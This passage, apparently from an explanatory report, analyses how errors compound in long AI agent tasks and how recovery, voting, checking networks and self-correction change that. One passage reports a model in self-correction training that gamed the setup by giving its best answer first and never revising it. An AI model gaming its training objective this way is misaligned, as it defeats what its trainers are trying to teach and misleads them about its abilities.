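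Repairs may also be more error-prone than ordinary work. If e′ is the error rate during rework, the critical value is at e′L = 1, whatever the rate on ordinary steps. An agent that errs on 1% of ordinary steps but 5% of rework steps reaches it at L = 20. Wang and colleagues collect some evidence of such a difference. SWE-agent, an early coding agent, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits when it ran on GPT-4, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder files could explain that gap, since an agent is more likely to fail on them both the first time and afterward. A second result comes from repeated runs of the same tasks with the same model on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use. One departure from the usual sequence of tool calls raised the chance that the next call would also depart from it by 22.7 percentage points, though a departure is not always an error.

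On short benchmark tasks, agents seem to be far below the critical value. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents took a median of two steps to recover from errors on desktop and web tasks. At a 1% error rate, that would make eL only 0.02. The average matters more than the median, and some recoveries took up to 78 steps on the desktop tasks and 48 on the web. But if one recovery in twenty took 78 steps and the rest took two, the average would still be under six. The bigger weakness is that the data include only successful recoveries, so an agent that got stuck until its time ran out would not be counted.

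### Why repairs may cost more on larger projects

The rework model gives a less encouraging result if L grows with the size of the project. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) describes how this happens in software. Drawing on his experience managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, Brooks estimates a 20–50% chance that fixing one defect introduces another. This corresponds to an eL of 0.2 to 0.5, so removing one defect for good takes between 1.25 and two fixes on average. Brooks offers no data for this range, and it describes human programmers half a century ago.

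Brooks's explanation applies fairly directly to agents. A defect tends to show up as a local failure but often has hard-to-see effects throughout the system, which a quick fix doesn't address. The person making the repair usually didn't write the code and is often junior. An agent that resumes a long project from a few pages of notes is in much the same position, even if it wrote the code itself. Brooks adds that, in theory, a programmer should rerun every earlier test after each fix. This takes a lot of work, which grows with the number of tests and so with the size of the program.

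Brooks also reports a study by Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady of successive releases of a large operating system. The number of modules (the separate parts of the program) rose linearly with each release, but the number that each release affected rose exponentially. Brooks concludes that fixing eventually "ceases to gain any ground" because each repair does as much harm as good. The project reached this critical value by growing, with no decline in the programmers' skill. If each release increased the work per repair by 10%, a team with a 1% error rate that started at L = 20 would reach L = 100 after about 17 releases.

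Engineers who study product design have a more general version. In 1997, *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* introduced the work transformation matrix, a table of how much rework each task causes in the others. The method predicts whether the rework will die down quickly or slowly, and the paper applies it to developing a car's brake system. Suppose that redoing any part of a project forces 5% of a redo on every other part. With 11 parts, the project takes twice as much work as it would with no rework. With 20 parts it takes 20 times as much, and with 21 the rework never ends. If each part affected only ten others, the total would stay at twice the original work however many parts there were. Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003), in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, take it as well known that coordinating interdependent work gets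 harder as projects grow, and say that researchers do not yet understand well enough whether that effect can be controlled.

An agent could therefore be below the critical value on small projects and above it on large ones. Suppose each error creates rework equal to a tenth of the project. At a 1% error rate, the total work is 1.11 times the useful work for a project of 100 useful steps, 2 times for one of 500 steps, and 10 times for one of 900 steps. The agent cannot expect to finish a project of 1,000 useful steps. Halving the error rate moves that limit to 2,000 steps. In this case the limit on length grows only in proportion to how rare errors become, as it does for an agent with no recovery, so the critical value produces no explosion in length.

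The result is very different if repair cost grows slowly, for example by ten steps each time the project doubles in size. The limit is then 1,024 steps at a 1% error rate and more than a million at 0.5%. If repair cost does not grow at all, there is no limit once eL is below 1. Whether better recovery leads to explosive growth in task length thus depends largely on how repair cost scales with project size, which nobody seems to have measured for AI agents.

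The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to label the errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median distance between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. If errors also stay hidden for two-thirds of longer runs, the amount of work built on them grows in proportion to the length of the run, which is the unfavourable case above. Failed runs are a biased sample, though, because runs in which an agent caught and fixed an error early would often have succeeded and so been left out.

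*SkillHorizon* (2026) measures how often five models passed a check after failing it. Within three more attempts, they passed 84.4% of the time on the smallest workloads and 69.6% of the time on workloads about 16 times as large, so the share of failures left unrepaired roughly doubled. Allowing seven attempts raised both pass rates by only about 3.5 points, and all five models still did worse on the largest workloads, by between 8 and 22 points. These figures measure r more directly than L, but the two are related because a repair that needs more attempts also takes more work.

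### Keeping repairs cheap

An agent can keep L low by checking its work often and saving a copy each time. Suppose a check takes five steps and catches every error made since the last one, and the agent then redoes that stretch from the saved copy. A stretch of k steps takes an average of (k + 5) / (1 − e)^k steps to get right. For a 500-step task at a 1% error rate, a single check at the end brings the total to about 77,000 steps, because the agent almost always has to start again. With a check every 20 steps, the whole task takes about 764. Checking after each step would take about 3,000, mostly for the checks. Longer tasks need proportionally more work, with no critical value, as long as each check still takes five steps and catches every error.

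Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind in *AgentRewind*. It saves the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the state of the files and programs it is working on, so the agent can return both to an earlier point and continue with what it learned from the failed attempt. In their tests on long engineering assignments, across several models, agents using the system succeeded more often and made more progress than with the alternatives they tried.

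Restoring an earlier state has limits that the arithmetic leaves out. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 cases. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after being restored. Carrying information over from the failed attempt, as AgentRewind does, might help with some of those. Restoring a saved copy also doesn't unsend an email or reverse a payment.

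Dividing a job can also limit the work each repair takes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that when an agent keeps one continuous history for a whole job, a mistake in one sub-task can influence decisions in unrelated ones, and finding where the trouble started takes a lot of work. Some planners therefore give each sub-task its own limited context, much like the project in which each part affects only ten others. This works best for jobs that divide cleanly, and METR leaves the most divisible ones out of its definition of a long task. Repeating a step several times and taking a vote is another option, but it works by lowering e, so that fewer repairs are needed.

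### The precedent from imitation learning

Robotics researchers worked out a version of this problem well before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a task, such as steering a car, from recordings of an expert. Once it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose the program disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over a task of T steps, the program's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

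T² × ε.

The square arises because the first mistake can affect every step after it. The program has at most an ε chance of making that mistake at any given step, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with up to T steps left to get wrong, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the program's total error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate this result and note that the bound is tight, meaning that for some tasks the total error does grow with the square of the length. In one example, each output depends on the one before, so a wrong output makes all the later ones wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. A program that errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output would average about 29 wrong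 outputs in 100 steps, compared with about one if mistakes did not carry over.

Their second result concerns a forgiving task. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost, provided that the expert takes over immediately afterwards (this u is unrelated to the one in the rework equation). Then the program's extra cost is at most

u × T × ε.

If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the cost of errors grows only in proportion to the length of the task. When ε is 0.01%, the first bound guarantees an extra cost of at most 1 for tasks of up to 100 steps, and the second, with u equal to 5, does so for up to 2,000. Halving ε raises these limits to 141 and 4,000 steps. Recovery therefore makes the achievable length grow faster as errors become rarer, though neither formula has a critical value.

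In the second formula, ε refers to the situations the program itself gets into, including those caused by its own mistakes. The program needs training on these situations, which DAgger, the method Ross and colleagues propose, provides. The program attempts the task, the expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains on the growing collection of corrections. They tested DAgger on handwriting recognition and two video games, Super Tux Kart and Super Mario Bros., and it beat earlier methods on the games. The commenter who defended LeCun's argument thought a language model would need much the same thing, a large supply of its own mistakes followed by corrections.

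The other condition, a small u, depends on the task rather than on the program, because u measures how hard it would be for the expert to undo a wrong action. On a task where even an expert would need a long time to recover, u can grow in proportion to T, and the total error can again grow with the square of T. The same problem arises when the effort of repair grows with the size of the project, and training alone cannot remove it.

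Later work found that how fast errors grow depends heavily on the kind of action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when a robot trained on demonstrations chooses from a continuous range of movements, its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof covers programs that respond smoothly and predictably to what they observe. Some popular robotics techniques, such as committing to several movements at once, can avoid the problem, and so can sufficiently varied demonstrations.

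Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, which is the easier case. Simchowitz and colleagues note that the damage from mistakes then grows at most polynomially with task length, as in Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound. They also cite a 2024 result by Dylan Foster and others that, with the training objective commonly used for text, task length may not add to the damage at all. That result assumes the model can learn to match the expert's behaviour very closely, and it bounds the total damage from mistakes. On a task where one unrecovered error makes the whole answer wrong, even a small total can mean failure.

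## Error correction by repetition and voting

An agent can also keep errors out of a task by attempting each step several times and acting only on the answer that most attempts agree on. This avoids the rework that limits an agent repairing its own mistakes. Mathematicians have studied this kind of redundancy since the 1940s, and some of their results contain a true critical value for how often a system's parts fail. Below that rate, redundancy can make a process of any length reliable, but above it, adding more of the same redundancy does not help.

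### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The earliest result concerns messages. In 1948 Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, extended the theory of communication to lines that corrupt what they carry. Suppose a line flips each bit, a 0 or a 1, with probability p. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority removes most errors, but driving the error rate towards zero this way takes ever more copies. Shannon proved that a sender who encodes long blocks of bits together can make errors as rare as desired at any speed below a fixed limit, the line's capacity. Here the capacity is

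1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

useful bits for each bit sent. At p = 10% it is 0.53, so slightly under two transmitted bits per useful bit are enough for a message of any length. The theorem assumes that the noise follows known statistics and that both ends encode and decode without mistakes.

Missing bits do much less harm than flipped ones, because the receiver can see where they are. If the line loses 10% of the bits, the capacity is 0.9. A sender who transmits two bits for every useful one can tolerate losing almost half of them, but can tolerate flips in only about 11%. This difference is a reason to care whether an agent notices its mistakes, even before asking whether it can fix them.

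Computation is harder to protect than a message, because the parts that do the correcting also fail. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated error as "an essential part of the process" and asked how to build around it. Take three copies of a signal, each wrong with probability x, and feed them to a component that outputs the majority. Two or three of the copies are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. If the component itself gives the wrong output with probability ε, the new signal is wrong with probability

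ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3x² − 2x³).

When this is repeated at every stage of a long computation, the signal's error rate settles at about 1.03% if ε is 1% and about 15% if ε is 10%. If ε exceeds one in six, the error rate approaches one-half, so the signal becomes no better than chance. A component that takes the majority of five inputs tolerates an ε of up to about 23%, and this limit approaches one-half as the number of inputs grows.

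Von Neumann thanked the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann for discussions that had stimulated the work. According to a passage from the history *Turing's Cathedral*, quoted in the blog post *reliable organization of unreliable* (2012), the pair could design circuits whose signal gradually improved even though each component was right only 51% of the time.

Repetition and voting require independent failures and a great deal of spare hardware. Von Neumann's scheme, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of lines and passes the bundle through "restoring" components that bring stray lines back into agreement. Without the bundle, the answer could never be more reliable than the last component that handles it. Gács (1986) also studied components with a constant chance of failure, and concluded that reliable computation with them requires massive parallelism and that stored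 information decays unless the system actively maintains it.

Quantum computers needed their own threshold theorem, which three groups proved independently in the 1990s. A code spreads each unit of data over several physical ones, so that an encoded operation fails only when two faults occur together. If a physical operation fails with probability q, the encoded one fails with probability of about c × q², where c is the number of pairs of faults that cause a failure. Encoding the encoded units applies the same formula again. With c at 100, an error rate of 0.1% falls to 0.01%, then one in a million, then one in ten billion, but a rate of 2% grows to 4%, then 16%. Repeated encoding reduces errors only if q is below 1/c, which is 1% in this example. The theorem assumes that faults are close to independent, that operations run in parallel and that fresh components are in steady supply.

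The physicist David Deutsch claimed more broadly in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that computation of unlimited length requires error correction, and that only digital systems can correct errors. A digital machine can round a voltage that has drifted slightly back to the nearest permitted value. In an analogue machine the drifted value is also permitted, so the error can't be detected. His claim that correction is necessary follows from the probability of completing n steps without error, (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows for any fixed error rate e above zero. This does not show that correction is sufficient, or how suddenly a system might acquire it.

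A computer copies a language model's tokens perfectly, but no rounding rule turns a wrong decision into the nearest right one. For example, "read the dates as month first" is as well formed as "read the dates as day first", whichever is correct. Wrong decisions therefore have to be detected another way, and the simplest candidate is to make several attempts and look for disagreement among them.

### One step per agent

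In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used that signal to get a language model through more than a million dependent steps. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), then failed almost completely as disks were added.

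MAKER starts a fresh agent for every move of the puzzle and gives it the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The agent returns the next move and the resulting position, and the next agent starts from there with no other record of earlier moves. The conversation therefore stays short, and the model never reads its own earlier mistakes, which led to more mistakes in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues.

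For each move, MAKER samples answers from the model until one has k more votes than any other. Answers count as the same vote only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly. Ordinary software counts the votes without error, so the system is closer to Shannon's setting, which assumes a perfect decoder, than to von Neumann's.

The system discards very long or badly formatted answers before counting the rest. Meyerson and colleagues discard badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, as many developers would, because they found that a model that gets the format wrong has often become confused earlier. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one discarded answer, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the rules allow one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached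 the length limit.

### How large a lead is enough

Let p be the chance that one vote is right, and suppose for simplicity that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. It contains some number j of wrong votes and j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse, and the result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The winning sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever j is. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, and the vote ends sooner or later, so the right answer wins with probability

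1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.9, a single vote is right 90% of the time. Requiring a lead of two votes raises this to 98.8%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.86%. Voting helps only when p exceeds one-half, because the ratio (1 − p)/p in the formula is then less than 1, and raising it to a higher power shrinks it towards zero. At exactly one-half, the ratio is 1 and the result is a coin toss whatever the lead. Below one-half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

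Voting works worst when all the wrong votes go to the same answer. If they are spread over many answers, the right one can win with much less than half of the votes, as *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out for open-ended reasoning problems. The method needs the right answer to be more common than any single wrong answer.

A task of s steps succeeds if the voting at every step does, which has probability (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s). For a 90% chance of completing a million steps, the voting at a step may go wrong only about once in 9.5 million times. At p = 0.99, the odds that a single vote is correct are 99 to 1. With a required lead of three, the voting goes wrong about once in 970,000 times, which is too often. With a lead of four, it goes wrong about once in 96 million times. Each vote adds 2p − 1 to the correct answer's lead on average, so reaching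 a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead needed for a million steps | Average votes per step | Lead needed for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 200 | 57 |
| 0.51 | 402 | about 20,000 | 575 |

Making the task a thousand times longer raises the required vote lead by less than half in every row. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows slightly faster than the length of the task. MAKER can draw the votes for each step in parallel.

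In principle, an accuracy of one-half is as sharp a threshold as von Neumann's error rate of one in six. For a user with a limited budget, the threshold is more gradual, because the number of votes needed per step grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance from one-half. Lowering accuracy from 0.6 to 0.51 multiplies that number by a hundred. With ten votes per step, a model that is right 90% of the time can complete a million-step task, but a model that is right 60% of the time cannot, even though it is also above the threshold.

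Voting also increases the effect of small reductions in the error rate. With a lead of three, the length at which half of attempts succeed is about 0.69 × (p/(1 − p))³ steps, so halving a small error rate makes that length about eight times as long, compared with twice as long without voting. If error rates halve at regular intervals, the length's doubling time falls to a third of what it would be without voting and then stays constant.

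The savings depend on voting after every step. If each step is right 99% of the time, then under Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, having each agent handle 100 steps before a vote is about twice as expensive as voting after every step. With 1,000 steps per agent it is more than 10,000 times as expensive, because an agent gets all 1,000 steps right only about four times in 100,000 attempts, and the vote needs several matching correct runs.

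### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated how often various models got a single move wrong. The error rates stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Small models that answer without lengthy reasoning did about as well as more advanced ones. The task needs at least a million calls, so even a flawless expensive model would have cost more. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they say saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models. They estimated that an open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but the service hosting it was less reliable.

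They aimed for a 95% chance of success, which required a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move took at least three answers, so the system called the model more than three million times. At roughly one error in 1,000, the same model without voting would have an even chance of getting through about 700 moves. By the formula, a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance of finishing. So redundancy can produce the sudden gain in task length that the argument about error recovery predicts, and on this puzzle it did so without any improvement to a cheap, unremarkable model.

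A few moves came close to going wrong. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. The count was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding both kinds brought it down. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this move the model repeatedly mistook the first disk on one list, disk 14, for the top one. Two of the competing answers made the same illegal move as a result, but MAKER counted their votes separately because they wrote the resulting position differently. With a few more shared mistakes like this one, the right answer might have lost.

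### What the task has to provide

The Towers of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. The prompt contains a complete rule for choosing every move, and the next agent needs only a short list of numbers describing the position. Each step has one correct answer, so software can compare answers character by character. By METR's definition, the puzzle is a very short task repeated a million times, not a long task.

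Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They distinguish "insight" (working out a plan) from "execution" (carrying it out) and claim to have solved only execution. They also grant that a simple program solves the puzzle, but defend the puzzle as a test of whether language models can carry out many steps in a row. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into small enough steps.

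They first explored that question with multiplication, which language models do badly when the numbers are long. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces or voted on how to combine the results. As the number of votes rose, gpt-4.1-mini reached a perfect score on five-digit by five-digit multiplication and 95% on six-digit by six-digit. But multiplication problems have a standard way of being split up and a single right answer, so the method may not work as well on tasks that lack these features.

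An agent could divide the hospital analysis into 200 steps only after working out most of the plan, and votes would be split among several sensible definitions of readmission. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Such a judge also makes mistakes, so the system again faces the problem von Neumann studied, in which the parts that correct errors can fail too. The method would still suit some steps, such as parsing one date format or checking that a merged table has as many rows as its sources, because software can compare the answers.

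### Errors that voters share

Voting on the merge itself would probably have changed nothing. If a model reads every date as month first because most dates in its training data were written that way, ten samples will agree on the wrong reading, and the unanimous vote will give no sign of the error.

As the number of votes grows, the error rate per step generally falls to the share of steps on which the model's most common answer is wrong, a limit that follows from the analysis in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. If that share is one step in 10,000, half of attempts fail within about 6,900 steps, and extra votes cannot help. The million-step run succeeded because the puzzle had no such step for gpt-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues had checked this beforehand on 10,000 moves, and two separate runs of the model never failed on the same move. That was weak evidence,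 because at an error rate of one in 1,000, even a fair tendency to fail on the same moves could have produced no overlap.

A common way to express the problem is to count effective votes. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, then N votes are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), written about a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth about 2.6. A thousand attempts would be worth about 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a matching result for voters whose chance of error depends partly on a hidden factor common to all of them. In that model, if each voter is right 90% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.3, the majority is still wrong on about 1% of questions however many vote. An agent voting on every step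 would then go from an even chance of finishing seven steps to an even chance of finishing about 70. The formula for independent votes promises it any length at all.

One remedy is to make the voters differ. Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt for each sample or using different models for different roles. Rewording might well fix a glitch like the misread list, but it looks less promising for mistakes of reasoning. *Model Capability Dominates* examined a system that gave each attempt its own strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, and concluded that this does not make the errors independent enough to matter.

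Different models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that get a question wrong tend to pick the same wrong answer, and that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. If that holds, models' errors will overlap more as the models improve. Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions leave few ways to be wrong, so agents would probably agree less often on their mistakes in open-ended tasks.

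Voting clearly helps in other settings. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems from sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer, and infers that the errors in those solutions were closer to independent than to fully shared. It also cites later work in which the gain shrank as the model improved. For long tasks, the error rate after voting matters more than the size of the gain.

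### Networks of agents that check one another

Agents can also check answers instead of counting them. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) used the mathematics of low-density parity-check codes, a family of error-correcting codes, to work out when a network of checking agents will settle a whole task. They model a task as many linked claims, each true or false, such as "this step of the proof is valid". One agent judges each claim and either gets it right or abstains. Verifiers then test small groups of claims together, and the agents exchange results for several rounds so that one verifier's results can help another.

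The cleanest case has each claim in three groups and six claims in each group, with a verifier that reports only whether the number of true claims in its group is even or odd. If five of the six are known, the report settles the sixth. Let ε be the chance that an agent abstains, and x the chance that a claim is still unsettled when one of its verifiers needs it. Another verifier fails to settle that claim unless all five of its companions are known, which leaves it unsettled with probability 1 − (1 − x)^5. The claim stays open only if its own agent abstained and both of its other verifiers failed, so after the next round

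x becomes ε × (1 − (1 − x)^5)².

If x starts at ε and the update is repeated, x falls to zero when ε is below about 0.4294 and gets stuck above zero when ε is higher. The argument about agents depends on this kind of jump. At 42% abstention the network eventually settles essentially every claim, while at 45% about 32% of the claims stay open permanently.

The jump occurs only if verifiers always return a result and messages always arrive. If either sometimes fails, some claims stay open at every abstention rate, and how many depends on which one fails. With 40% abstention and ten percentage points of other failures, 33% of claims stayed open when those failures were all lost messages, and 15% when they were all verifiers returning nothing.

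Real tests pass if everything in the group is right and fail otherwise, rather than reporting whether the number of faulty claims is odd or even. A pass settles the whole group, but a failure identifies the faulty claim only when every other claim in the group is already known to be sound. Two faulty claims in one group can therefore keep each other from being identified, and the sharp threshold for settling everything disappears even when the verifiers work perfectly. In Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik's example, with 20% abstention and a few failures elsewhere, the share of unsettled claims levelled off at about 9.5% for sound claims and 13% for faulty ones.

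The theory also assumes that the links between claims rarely form short loops, because evidence that returns through a loop adds nothing new. When Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik simulated networks with many short loops, up to 4.7 times as many claims stayed open as the theory predicts. Software projects may well resemble those networks, since many of their parts depend on the same few files. All the tests were simulations of the theory's model, and none used a language model.

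The threshold of 43% is much higher than the one in six that von Neumann's three-input components can tolerate, mainly because an abstention is visible. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that agents and verifiers abstain when they do not know the answer, that every verdict they do give is correct, and that failures are not shared. They say that a different theory is needed for confident mistakes, such as a fixed set of tests that all pass although the code is wrong. They list MAKER among their applications but describe the likeness as only structural, since MAKER votes among samples that can be confidently wrong.

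## How well language models notice and correct their own mistakes

When a model works alone, without other voters or a verifier to check its work, whether it catches a mistake depends on how well it judges its own text. Researchers test this ability, which they call intrinsic self-correction, by having a model answer a question and then fix any mistakes without running code, looking anything up or learning whether it was right. Results from these tests apply only partly to agents that use tools, because those agents get feedback such as error messages but can also make irreversible mistakes.

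### Three skills and the cost of false alarms

To recover from an error, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and repair it. Suppose it detects half of its errors, locates 80% of the ones it detects and repairs 75% of the ones it locates. Its recovery probability r is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3.

A second look can still make such a model less accurate. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When it checks its work, it fixes 6 of the 20 wrong answers, but it also flags 16 of the right answers as mistaken and changes 8 of those to wrong ones. It ends with 78 right answers.

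Let a be the accuracy of the first answers and f the share of right answers that the second look spoils. The second look helps only if

f < r × (1 − a) / a.

If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers (r = 0.3) and is right half the time, self-correction raises its accuracy only if it spoils fewer than 30% of its right answers. The limit falls to 7.5% at 80% accuracy and 0.3% at 99%. An agent on a long task usually needs per-step accuracy of 99% or more, so re-examining every step helps only if it spoils fewer than about three in a thousand correct steps.

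A model that is good at one of the three skills is not always good at the others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured them separately and found that a Claude model detected 10% of errors, while the older GPT-3.5 detected 82%. Yet both corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a DeepSeek model that was stronger overall. The paper attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors, which resist correction. If so, e and r do not improve independently, because a model that stops making shallow mistakes has a lower error rate, but its remaining mistakes are harder to repair.

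### Early failures and the first success

Several early papers reported large gains from letting a model review its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of those gains came from using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which kept it from changing right answers to wrong ones. They removed this help and had each model answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds.

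Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review and correct its own answers to 200 school maths word problems from GSM8K. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When they used the correct answers to decide when it should stop, its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on commonsense questions after a single round. GPT-4's loss amounts to only 13 questions, but without the correct answers, none of the four models they tested improved on the maths or the commonsense questions, and rewording the request for a review did not help. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

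"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compared review with voting on GSM8K. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers scored 83.0% after producing nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Review should therefore be compared with the same number of independent attempts, as well as with the model's first answer.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks using feedback it wrote itself through prompting alone. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, and after fine-tuning (further training) on a large amount of data. It also worked on a few unusual tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts a model can check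 one at a time. They found that the bottleneck was producing the feedback, mostly detecting and locating errors, although many researchers had assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training could improve self-correction. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. The second attempt corrected about 10% of the wrong answers but made 30% of the right ones wrong.

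Training on examples of wrong answers followed by corrected ones barely helped, for two reasons. The first was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, while the trained model made different ones and corrected them less well. Ross and colleagues had met the same problem in robotics and solved it by training on the learner's own mistakes. The second reason was that the model could do well in training by giving its best answer first and leaving it unchanged. In one variant, no second attempt corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

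Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, they rewarded good second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's, so that there were still mistakes to fix. In the second, they trained both answers and added a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one, with an equal penalty for the reverse. The trained model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second.

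Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's accuracy on maths by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so the model had mainly learned when to leave its answer alone. It still fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers, and correcting that share of errors lengthens the tasks an agent can finish by about 17%. On coding problems it learned more about repair, and the share of all problems that its second attempt corrected rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

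### Second looks by newer models

In July 2026 the survey *The Horizon Gap* still reported that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested more recent models, suggests that whether self-correction helps depends heavily on the task. The study gave five models a second look at several kinds of problem. One was satisfiability, which requires choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Another was the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks.

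They reported changed answers as shares of all questions. Dividing by the number of answers that were wrong or right at first gives r and f for each model:

| Model | Logical formulas: wrong answers fixed | Logical formulas: right answers spoiled | Reasoning questions: wrong answers fixed | Reasoning questions: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
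| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57% | 0.7% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers on the formulas and spoiled none of its right ones. On the reasoning questions, it spoiled right answers at almost twice the rate at which it fixed wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. So a model's r can differ from task to task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model on both tasks, got only 3% of the formulas wrong at first. On the reasoning questions, it was right 84% of the time at first and would have lost accuracy only if it had spoiled more than 4.8% of its right answers. It spoiled 3.5%, and its accuracy rose by one point.

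The gains across the reasoning tasks were larger where answers were easier to check. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how checkable each task was, and the ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain. Scores fell when a task had no clear right answer. In the word-association game Codenames, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and ended with a lower score.

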